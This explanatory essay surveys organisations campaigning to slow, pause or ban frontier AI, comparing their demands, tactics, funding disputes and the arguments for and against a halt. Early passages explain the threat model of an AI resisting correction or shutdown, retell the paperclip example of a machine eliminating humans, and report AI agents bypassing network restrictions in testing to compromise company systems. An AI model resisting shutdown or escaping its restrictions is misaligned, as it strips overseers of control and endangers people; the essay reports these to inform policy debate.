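# Who is trying to slow or stop advanced AI, and how their strategies differ

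## What does it mean to slow or stop AI, and who is trying to do it?

Since 2023, several organisations have campaigned to slow, pause or ban the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Most are young and small. Their members fear that a few companies, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are building systems that nobody will be able to control. The organisations disagree about how long development should stop, whether people should be allowed to keep using existing systems, and whether to press voters, legislators or the companies.

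*Compute* is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, measured in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it has long since been surpassed. *Transformative AI* means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and *superintelligence* means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all of it.

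Campaigners use "AGI" and "superintelligence" loosely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale technological risks since 2014, applies "superintelligence" to AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Stop AI, a protest group, uses "AGI" for a machine more intelligent and more economically productive than any one person in every domain, which others would probably call superintelligence. This loose usage does little harm in protest slogans but matters a good deal when someone drafts a law.

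The worry that such a system could escape control begins with how AI is made. Developers train a modern AI system on data and adjust it until its behaviour looks right, instead of writing it line by line, so they cannot simply read off what it will pursue in circumstances they never tested. If a weak system has slightly wrong goals, somebody notices and corrects it. A system far more capable than its makers might foresee the correction and prevent it, since being switched off would keep it from achieving almost any goal. Morgan (2026), in a report on the San Francisco protesters, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that is ordered to make as many paperclips as possible and eliminates human beings along the way. The machine needs neither malice nor consciousness to do this. Speed makes the problem worse. Stop AI argues that an AI better at AI research than the best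 human expert could redesign itself repeatedly and pass from AGI to superintelligence before anyone could react.

Experts differ widely on how likely this is. PauseAI, a network of local protest groups, reports in its *FAQ* that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, anywhere from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%, while the median among AI researchers in general is 5%. It notes that both groups are self-selected, in opposite directions. PauseAI does not regard current models as a threat to human existence. There is some evidence of smaller escapes. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) bypassed network restrictions during internal testing and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This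 was far less serious than extinction, but campaigners can now cite a real incident as well as thought experiments.

### The open letter of March 2023

Today's campaigns go back to the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, about a week after GPT-4's release. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

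Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter calling for a pause in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that they did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter was released, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. The early list was not entirely reliable because the letter leaked before its embargo ended and pranksters added people who had never signed. The institute then tightened its checks.

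No laboratory stopped, and according to Morgan the companies went on at full speed. The letter gave them little reason to stop, since it relied on voluntary agreement and, as Fortune noted at the time, did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. The Future of Life Institute suspected that the laboratories wanted to pause and kept going only because they feared one another. If so, an appeal to each company's conscience could not have worked without some assurance that the others would pause too.

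The six-month pause also had few real defenders. *Pause For Thought*, a review of a debate held later in 2023, recounts that the organisers could not find one participant to argue for the letter's request, though many had signed it. Most participants thought the companies had more than six months of preliminary work ahead of them anyway, so the pause might have barely slowed them. The letter was a compromise between several positions, and people had signed to support one or another of them. Those positions have since become separate demands, each with its own organisation.

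### From a slowdown to a permanent ban

A *slowdown*, the mildest of these demands, means that development continues at a deliberately lower pace. Companies could agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grows, an idea that OpenAI had itself suggested and that the 2023 letter quoted. PauseAI (2024) lists two measures that would slow development without any cap: forbidding developers to train on copyrighted material, and holding them liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. Work on chatbots, medical AI and the next frontier model would continue, but the frontier model would arrive later. Because development never stops, a slowdown has no natural end. Its value depends entirely on what people do with the extra time.

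Under a *conditional pause*, a developer promises to stop if the others verifiably stop too. Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco group founded by Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, wants the head of every major laboratory to commit publicly to pausing frontier development "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he came because of the elegance of this sentence and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The demand is appealing because a chief executive who signs gives up nothing until all the competitors have signed too, and can no longer blame them for a refusal to sign. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* describes the pause as a halt to training larger models, with existing systems still in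 use and researchers moving to narrower applications and to safety. The pledge doesn't say when development could resume, but at a march in September 2026 the organisers asked for a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules exist, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

The weak point is the word "credibly". Unless somebody can check what a rival laboratory is training, the condition never comes true and the promise never binds. (The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning think tank, uses "conditional" in another sense. Under its proposed treaty, states would pause once AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable, so the trigger is danger and has nothing to do with what competitors do.)

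PauseAI asks for a *pause by treaty*, which would be binding on companies. Every member state of the United Nations would sign, and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve large training runs and the release of new models. The October 2024 version of the proposal applied to any model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or seems likely to exceed GPT-4 in capability. It would not cover image-recognition software that helps doctors diagnose cancer, and PauseAI says that almost all existing AI would remain legal. The pause would end when developers know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI says that nobody should ever train such systems if this proves impossible.

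A *ban on superintelligence* would prohibit one kind of AI and leave the rest alone. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* presents a prohibition as the way to prevent human extinction, and the Future of Life Institute called for one in a 2025 statement that has over 134,000 signatures. By September 2026, there were bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban combined with a pause on all advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules. A person who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

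Loose vocabulary creates a problem for the campaign. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI. They announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its model Astra, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra might qualify as AGI. If it does, a literal reading of the bill would outlaw a product already on sale and require the new agency to supervise its destruction.

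A demand can also be more severe than its name implies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that has worked on the control of advanced AI for more than two decades, has drafted an agreement against the "premature" creation of superintelligence. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests a strict upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for any training run. That is a tenth of PauseAI's threshold, and too little to train GPT-4 again by the same methods.

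Stop AI is at the far end of the range, demanding a *permanent ban on AGI*. It wants governments to forbid the development of general-purpose models and destroy those that exist, starting with everything that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. This would eliminate ChatGPT and its rivals, along with all AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Under its written proposal, the cap on neural networks would later fall to 10¹² FLOP, with older systems above it phased out slowly so that infrastructure does not collapse. Stop AI expects this to leave room for some specialised tools, but a cap that low would catch nearly every useful neural network, including cancer-diagnosis software. The group seems to have confused the total number of operations in training with a computer's speed per second, since an ordinary graphics card performs 10¹² operations in less than a second. Nothing would end the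 ban, because Stop AI believes no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever.

Some campaigners say "not until it is safe" and others say "never". Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, puts both on the same side in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). He divides people who worry about AI into those who want to reach superintelligence first and safely, and those who want nobody to race for it. In the discussion of his post, one commenter objected that "never" and "not until safe" are different positions. Others replied that they could not name any recommendation on which the two would differ while anyone can still act. A legislature can lift a permanent ban, and a pause lasts forever if its condition is never met. A dissenter pointed out that people who hope for superintelligence eventually might oppose steps that ruin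 the chance of ever building it, but granted that in practice the two groups mostly ask for the same things.

PauseAI and Stop AI both want governments to halt the training of larger frontier models now. They disagree about whether anyone can ever make such systems safe, but neither has to settle that factual question before the halt begins, so their positions on new models seem to be the same in practice. They differ on models that people already use. PauseAI would leave these running and Stop AI would delete them, so a legislator would have to choose between the two policies.

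### The groups and how they work

The organisations also differ in whom they try to influence. A *populist* approach (the term is neutral here) seeks a halt by organising many ordinary people. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race work this way, as does Evitable, a newer group that David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, set up to inform and organise the public. A *technocratic* approach means persuading officials and drafting the laws, treaties and checks that a halt would need. ControlAI, MIRI and, for the most part, the Future of Life Institute take this approach. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls ControlAI's strategy an "inside game" and notes that it organises no demonstrations. *Direct action* means disrupting or confronting developers in person, sometimes illegally. Stop AI specialises in this. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido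 Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and left because its leaders would not allow them to break the law.

There are also people inside the companies, who have no common organisation or demand. Some resign and warn the public, as Mrinank Sharma did when he left the leadership of Anthropic's safeguards research team. Others speak up but stay. In a November 2026 post reported by Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry had to leave its "default path", but he did not ask for a halt.

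| Group | Founded | Demand | Main method | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2000 | International agreement that caps training compute until superintelligence can be safe | Research and draft treaties | Governments |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Six-month pause (2023); prohibition of superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it (2025) | Open letters, policy papers | Governments, public opinion |
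| PauseAI | 2023 | Pause by treaty | Lawful protests, local groups | The public, politicians |
| ControlAI | 2023 | Ban on superintelligence | Persuading legislators, advertising | Legislators |
| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanent ban on AGI; destruction of existing general-purpose models | Blockades and other civil disobedience | AI companies, the public |
| Stop the AI Race | Active by July 2026 | Conditional pause, backed by a treaty | Marches between company offices | Company heads and staff, governments |
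| Dissenting employees | No organisation | From stronger safeguards to a halt | Resignations, public warnings | Employers, governments |

These categories describe what the groups usually do, but the groups also act outside them. PauseAI plans both to protest and to lobby politicians. Stop AI blocks office doors and hopes that civil disobedience will draw 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest, which is a populist aim, but it addresses its demands to governments and even specifies the qualifications of staff in a new federal agency. Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025 and now leads marches with police present. His September 2026 march could be called populist, technocratic or an appeal to insiders. It began at OpenAI, where the protesters urged employees to quit, and finished at City Hall, where they asked the mayor of San Francisco and the Board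 of Supervisors to declare a local AI emergency, as Africanews reported.

Relations between the groups also change. In late 2025 PauseAI's American branch said that it did not work with Stop AI and never had. *Protest calls for AI treaty* (Middlebrook, 2026) reports that a year later members of both joined a San Francisco march, which Stop the AI Race had organised to ask the American and Chinese leaders for a treaty. Some opponents of frontier AI have also gone to court, a strategy that has no column in the table. In the same month as the march, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop five developers from building and releasing new models, arguing that these are a public nuisance (Common Dreams, *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*).

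Journalists often call all these people "anti-AI", a label PauseAI rejects. When Transformer published its guide to the groups, PauseAI members wrote in to say "we are anti-AGI", and the editors added a note that the groups do not all oppose every form of AI. PauseAI also says that many of its members consider themselves techno-optimists who had looked forward to the technology. The objection is consistent with PauseAI's official demand, but individual members can be stricter. Gregory John Ward, its Bay Area coordinator, told Middlebrook that he personally would withdraw some models already on the market, because he thinks a model that is not provably safe should not be in use. Stop AI's answer to whether it wants to ban all AI is "Not necessarily".

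## Why do many people who fear advanced AI not campaign for a halt?

Most of the people who first worried that AI might wipe out humanity did not try to stop anyone from building it. They worked on *alignment*, research into making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and some joined or founded AI companies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) found it strange that her colleagues had spent a decade and a half trying to design a morally perfect superhuman machine, yet thought it delusional to hope that people could agree not to build a dangerous one.

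Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, published the essay three months before the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. She used "slowing down" to mean anything from a general fall in funding to a halt on some kinds of work until people could be confident they were safe, which covers most of what campaigners now ask for. Her tentative answer to whether anyone should slow AI down was "probably". She complained that people who relished enormous difficulties in technical research gave up on politics because it was difficult.

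### Grace's answers to the reluctant

Many of Grace's colleagues assumed that useful technologies always get built. She replied that people often hold them back out of caution or distaste. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even though there was no explicit agreement to avoid it. By her account, the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases show that a society can delay something valuable, and the vaccine ban is a reminder that delay can kill people. The cases are weaker evidence about delaying something that large companies already sell.

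The most common fear was that if careful people slow down, careless ones (a reckless company, or China) will build advanced AI first. Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds spends 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. She then added a chance that building by either player destroys everything, in which case both lose their 10 units. The table gives the average result for player A.

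| | No risk of destruction | 50% risk | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Without any risk, A and B each do better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. This is the usual picture of an arms race. At a 50% risk, A should copy B. If B builds, A loses 6 by building and 10 by holding back. If B holds back, A loses 1 by building and nothing by holding back. If A and B trust each other, both can therefore hold back, and neither has a reason to cheat.

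With these payoffs, building is always the better choice when the risk is below 45% and never when it is above 90%. Grace made the numbers up, and the penalty for extinction, ten times the cost of building, is obviously too small. A heavier penalty lowers the 45% threshold but not the 90% one, because a player whose rival is building faces the same danger either way. So even someone terrified of extinction may race if they're sure the other side is racing, and the choice depends heavily on whether each side can see what the other is doing.

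Grace also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one version, the rival puts everything into speed, and an unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The best policy is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. She conceded that the models were probably not very good, but thought they were better than the intuition that one must obviously race.

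Other colleagues imagined that slowing AI would take something close to a world government. Grace pointed out that people coordinate without one all the time. People don't eat sand, because it does them no good, and they don't wear Victorian dress in the street, because others would find it odd. The sand comparison works only for people who already believe AI would kill them. The comparison with Victorian dress is more promising, because disapproval can spread well beyond the people who accept the original reason for it.

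AI safety researchers also had friends in the companies, and some thought that campaigning against those friends' work would be a betrayal, or would at least make the safety researchers lose their influence. Grace answered that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that nobody has a moral right to endanger it. She argued that if the companies might retaliate, people should call that a risk of punishment rather than accuse the cautious side of treachery. The objection also applied only to people inside the safety community.

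Some people thought a delay of a few years was pointless. She replied that each extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years to do something useful, and that politics and opinion can change quickly, as they did when Covid spread in February 2020. Others thought the public could never understand the danger, but she had talked about it with taxi drivers and a make-up artist, who needed little convincing. She guessed that persuading the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories might be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. Sceptics also expected ignorant regulators to write bad rules. She thought that wrecking a car takes far less understanding than making it run, and that ignorant regulators already slow things down every day without trying.

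Some people feared that research, once stopped, would never start again. Grace found this so implausible that she struggled to argue against it. Stop AI now demands a permanent halt, which makes the fear less implausible.

She also suspected less respectable motives. People hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from dying, and she suggested that narrower medical AI might help with that. They disliked looking like Luddites, and she replied that refusing a lethal technology is about as Luddite as refusing radioactive toothpaste. Some associated "slow down AI" with terrorism, so she listed more ordinary methods, such as moving research money or agreeing on safety precautions. She also noticed a habit of treating obstacles as worthless unless they would stop AI permanently, even though they could still delay it. She mostly sympathized with people who found the work fascinating or hated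 conflict, rather than arguing with them.

She thought several objections "could basically all go either way". Faster progress now might be safer than a sudden leap later, safety research might work best on advanced systems, and careful people perhaps should be present when the companies make decisions. These objections make up much of the case against a pause today.

### The case against a pause, and the replies

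*Overhang* is progress that builds up while nobody is allowed to use it. The argument is that during a pause on large training runs, chip makers could still make better chips and researchers could still find better algorithms. When the pause ended, developers would use all these improvements at once, and the next model would be far more capable than the last, with no intermediate models to learn from. On this view, the pause would have made things worse, because a sudden jump in capability is more dangerous than steady progress.

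Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every year the compute available for the largest training run doubles and better algorithms halve the compute needed for any given result. Training then becomes four times as effective each year. Without a pause, developers reach 4, 16 and then 64 times today's level over three years. If a three-year pause doesn't stop progress in chips and algorithms, developers stay at today's level until it ends and then jump straight to 64 times that level.

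One reply is that the pause has not brought the 64-fold model forward, since developers would have reached it after three years anyway. People have lost the two intermediate models but gained three years without anything more dangerous than today's models. The size of the jump also depends on chips and algorithms improving at full speed during the pause, and companies barred from training larger models have less reason to pay for those improvements. If the pause cut yearly growth from fourfold to 1.8-fold, the jump would be about sixfold. A government could also raise the limit gradually. If it allowed one fourfold step a year after the pause, developers would build both intermediate models and would not reach the 64-fold model until the sixth year.

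So overhang is a good reason to end a long pause gradually, but a much weaker reason not to start one. It also makes a pause harder to enforce, because better algorithms let a training run of any permitted size produce a more powerful model each year.

Another objection is that safety researchers need the newest models. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so research on weaker ones could miss them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some researchers feel their work is less relevant without access to the companies' models. In Grace's version of the argument, if people can only slow AI by a limited amount, they should save the delay for just before the dangerous system, when safety work is most productive.

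Supporters of a pause answer that researchers could still study existing models, which nobody fully understands. They add that theoretical work on alignment needs no new models and has received very little effort. If researchers ran out of useful work, governments could let development resume. This reply assumes that governments can stop and restart AI development more or less at will. If they can stop it only once, the timing matters, but somebody has to recognise the last safe moment before it passes. It is hard to see who would do this reliably while companies compete to release the next model.

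People who argue for working inside the companies expect them to build advanced AI whatever outsiders say. They argue that a few people will decide how much to test it and when to release it, and that if careful people refuse those jobs, less careful ones will take them. Grace was particularly sceptical of this. On the usual account of the danger, a superhuman machine with the wrong goals takes control regardless of what its makers wanted, so the feelings of the person who switches it on hardly matter. But she added that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

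Another, historical reply comes from *What just happened?*, which argues that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety, while the distinction between making AI safe and making it capable lost most of its meaning. If that is right, careful insiders contributed to the race as well as failing to slow it. The charge applies more to researchers whose safety work makes a product easier to sell than to those who can block a release, so anyone defending insiders should specify which kind of job they mean.

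A pause could also lead to deaths, if advanced AI would have cured the diseases that people die of in the meantime. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year from all causes. Even on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent every one of those deaths from its first day, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of at most roughly 0.75% of the people alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 30% could easily believe that a year of work would lower it that much, but someone who puts it at 1% could not. The case for a pause is stronger if medical AI continues meanwhile, as PauseAI proposes, or if future generations count.

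In one version of this argument, AI would protect humanity from other extinction risks, so hurrying might lower the total risk. Grace listed this claim but replied only that she had not heard it lately. It can succeed only if those other risks are large compared with the risk from AI, which few people who fear AI believe.

The mildest critics of a halt want a slowdown instead. They say that nobody knows when to begin a pause or how to tell that it is safe to end one. A slowdown avoids both decisions because it could start at once and continue until superintelligence arrives. For example, one year of progress at the 2025 rate could be spread over five to ten years. Safety researchers would still get new models to study, and there would be time for workers to retrain and governments to write laws.

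Choosing the right speed is just as hard, however. Continued development also does not show whether the next step is safe, because surviving the last model is poor evidence about a more powerful one. A pause is probably easier to write into law, too, since an inspector can check a fixed limit more easily than a rate of progress that nobody knows how to measure. Some people would combine the two policies by stopping development after each new generation of models until scientists broadly agree that they understand it. This seems better than either constant slow development or a single long pause, although it would require the same authority to block development that a pause does.

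Many people accept some of these replies and still don't campaign, because they expect to lose. They think the safety community would waste what little political influence it has on a demand that makes it sound unreasonable. They prefer to ask for measures such as transparency rules, which are harder for opponents to attack. Some worry that a mass movement would become hostile to technology in general. A few PauseAI supporters admit that it embarrasses them, because holding a placard lacks the prestige that writing a policy report has among their colleagues.

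In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes reply that the belief that the AI race is unstoppable is self-fulfilling, because it is one of the main reasons nobody tries to stop it. They add that a body of voters who care about catastrophic risk would help any serious safety law pass, even if a pause never did. This is a fair answer to people who think campaigning is useless, but it does less to reassure those who think demanding a pause hurts the chances of a smaller reform.

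### The two camps and the people who fit neither

In 2023, company heads and their critics signed the same short statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* argues that this agreement hid a division between those who want to win the race to superintelligence (Camp A), usually because they think superintelligence is inevitable, and those who want no race (Camp B). None of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, though Tegmark invited them all.

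Tegmark also thought that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B wants legally binding standards like those for medicines, which independent experts must approve before sale. He did not claim that a person's employer determines their camp. Someone at a leading company had said he would sign if he did not fear for his career, and Tegmark offered to hold such signatures until an agreed number of colleagues had joined.

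Many of the people who replied could not say which group they belonged to. One proposed sorting people by what they consider nearly impossible. Some focus on building superintelligence safely because stopping the race seems nearly impossible to them, while others try to stop the race because building it safely under competition seems nearly impossible. A third group is unsure about both and wants to keep both efforts funded and staffed. Another commenter called this third group "fake", arguing that most people who claim to be undecided actually support racing. Someone else objected that a position isn't fake just because many of its adherents are insincere.

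One commenter had wanted to "build it before someone evil" but gave up on that after realising how hard alignment is. The commenter now thought humanity would neither stop AI nor control it, proposed a "camp D" for doomers, and was willing to help both of Tegmark's camps in case either had a chance. Others sided with Camp A on the main question but wanted companies to spend a larger share of their money on safety.

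An OpenAI employee refused to sign because they thought a term so loosely defined would make bad law, and that a prohibition might drive companies and countries to develop AI in secret, where no outsider could check its safety. Tegmark had already answered the first objection, saying he expected legislators to settle definitions once enough people wanted a ban, as they did with child pornography. One of his supporters noted that the statement need not lead to a law, since biologists observed a moratorium on some genetic experiments in 1975 without one. Neither answer addresses the risk of secret development, which is the more serious objection.

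One commenter agreed that Tegmark's distinction mattered but feared that naming two sides would push people into them. The distinction is useful for predicting who will sign a petition, but it poorly describes people who think a halt is desirable and also unachievable. They seem to be a large part of the community.

### Money and complicity

Campaigners for a halt often blame the cautious majority for the lack of progress. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026), who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, accuses most AI policy organisations and think tanks of caring too much about respectability. He writes that before the campaign began, many of their experts warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and recommended raising current issues instead. He says they were wrong, and that 112 British lawmakers have since supported the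 campaign. ControlAI makes a broader charge in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), blaming the lack of international agreements on experts who discuss extinction at parties but avoid the subject in public.

Some readers of that plan thought that speaking openly about AI's dangers had already done harm. They pointed out that Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI after hearing that AI was dangerous, and that politicians who hear the same thing may decide to build weapons. A defender of the plan answered that the entrepreneurs and researchers had just kept doing their jobs, whereas a democratic government spreads its decisions over many people and should be more careful. One critic was not persuaded, arguing that the job of politicians is to get power.

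Critics also fault Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has long been the field's largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. On LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety community argues, critics accuse it of refusing to back people who try to stop the companies. They point to friendships between its staff and people at Anthropic, and to Moskovitz's investment in that company. Some say its influence made others reluctant to speak in public. Groups that want to restrict AI have relied more on other donors, such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

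Open Philanthropy says in its defence that it has limited money and staff and turns down most requests, so a refusal proves little about its motives. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of its staff, also disputes that public campaigning does most of the good. He credits most of the concrete progress, such as export controls on chips, a European code of practice and the companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people who worked for years behind the scenes. He grants that public argument may be necessary but says it is far from sufficient. His list is respectable, but nothing on it was meant to halt development, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped from its policy what many had read as a promise to pause. The investment gives critics a reason to watch for bias. It doesn't show that bias decided any particular grant, because a funder who sincerely preferred quiet work would have made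 much the same choices.

ControlAI has faced suspicion from the same community. Someone on LessWrong accused its leaders of being consistently deceptive and of deliberately blurring extinction with other dangers of AI. Miotti, its founder and chief executive, replied with a list of articles and parliamentary testimony since 2023 in which he and his colleagues had spoken plainly about extinction, and asked for examples of the alleged deception. The list is evidence against the claim that ControlAI hides its real concern, though it doesn't rule out that some other campaign was misleading.

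The bitterest dispute concerns Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch. She had spent a decade as an organiser in *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many AI safety researchers come from. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she writes that she had to quit her job to work on PauseAI and eventually lost a community she loved. She stopped commenting on the movement's forum after moderators reprimanded her for, as she puts it, being upset that many of its members were part of the problem. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she says she blames people for being afraid of opposing the AI companies or of losing the legitimacy that comes from associating with them, not for preferring another strategy.

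Elmore condemns individuals as well as companies. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he published a long explanation in which he granted that companies like it had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called it "grade A cope". *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her, explains why she is so severe. The interviewer had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith's anguished reasoning, but he found her view clarifying, and it made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. In *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, Shapira objects to her habit of psychoanalysing people but credits her with bringing out uncomfortable truths and widening what others are willing to say.

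Her method also has some support in Grace's essay, which lists public reproof among the ways to slow AI and notes that a small group can establish a norm by shaming those who break it. If enough people came to see working at an AI company as disgraceful, the companies would struggle to hire. But the people who care most about safety would probably be the first to leave or stay away, and whether that helps depends on how much good they would have done at the companies.

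Elmore's critics think she is often unfair and drives away people she needs. Some say she has accused them, without grounds, of conspiring with AI companies. The co-founder of an AI start-up complained that someone prominent in the movement had called him a "sellout and traitor". A commenter who attributed the insult to Elmore thought it unreasonable and said she did not speak for effective altruism. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told the forum's readers that those who had trusted OpenAI "were and are fools", and that she would write them off and turn to the general public. Commenters replied that only 5% of the forum's users in a survey wanted to accelerate AI. One person who objected to being written off had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts.

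## How does PauseAI expect a mass movement to win a pause?

PauseAI thinks that even politicians who agree with it may not act without pressure from voters. Two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, imagine an expert from ControlAI briefing a member of the European Parliament. The expert convinces her, but she does nothing, because acting would mean opposing an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and none of her voters has ever written to her about AI. If they had been writing for six months and seemed likely to remember the subject at the next election, the same briefing might lead her to act.

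In February 2026, PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. In Australia, a politician's staffer told a volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys had found that four people in five worried about its drawbacks. These anecdotes show that worried people rarely write to politicians. They are weaker evidence that politicians would act if people did write, because asking for more public support is also a polite way to refuse.

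Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, used to work in quantitative finance, and he compares such politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when the whole market falls keeps their clients, but one who loses money alone goes broke. He thinks politicians who privately worry about AI are waiting for others to stand with them, and that a visible movement would do so.

### From worried voters to a treaty

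Da Rui and Fournes think a pause requires five conditions:

1. a public mandate so visible that leaders would gain politically by signing a treaty;
2. agreement among experts and other influential people that a pause is the responsible course;
3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusing to cooperate unattractive;
4. a technical and legal framework that governments could use immediately;
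5. the ability to turn a sudden crisis into political action.

PauseAI offers to help with the public mandate, the political will and the readiness for a crisis, and leaves the rest mostly to scientists and policy organisations. The idea of preparing for a crisis comes from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event suddenly brings in far more people than a movement normally has. Only a movement that already exists can make use of these people, so PauseAI wants to build one before anything terrible happens. It has tested its system for responding to such events once, when Anthropic released the model Claude Mythos.

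Political will in the major powers is the least plausible of the three conditions PauseAI hopes to supply. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, but PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia by June 2026, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Da Rui and Fournes hope that movements elsewhere will push a respected government to convene talks, as Britain did with its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. They also think that visible support in many countries for a pause would weaken the excuse that the other side will never stop.

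One reader who liked the strategy gave this as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it originated with American policymakers rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. An Australian volunteer replied that Australia gets on well with the United States and trades heavily with China. Another suggested that countries such as Indonesia and Singapore could propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender. These are good reasons for an Australian to volunteer, but they do little to persuade a donor who can choose where to send the money.

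PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also describes a route that needs no treaty. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. PauseAI argues that the whole industry would pause if any of the three did, so volunteers could lobby these companies or the governments with power over them. This would give a Dutch movement influence out of proportion to the country's size. The claim is too strong, however, because Google trains models on chips of its own design, and chips already installed would keep working if ASML closed. Stopping the supply would probably slow development over several years rather than pause it.

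*One year of PauseAI UK* describes two scenarios in which PauseAI's British chapter might win. In the first, it becomes a lobby of 10,000 dedicated volunteers, modelled on the American sugar industry, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. Twenty volunteers in each constituency would ask to meet their member of Parliament, and all would turn up. (Britain has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 people.) In the second, a serious but survivable AI disaster frightens millions of people. PauseAI UK announces a march, a million people come, and the prime minister promises to open negotiations.

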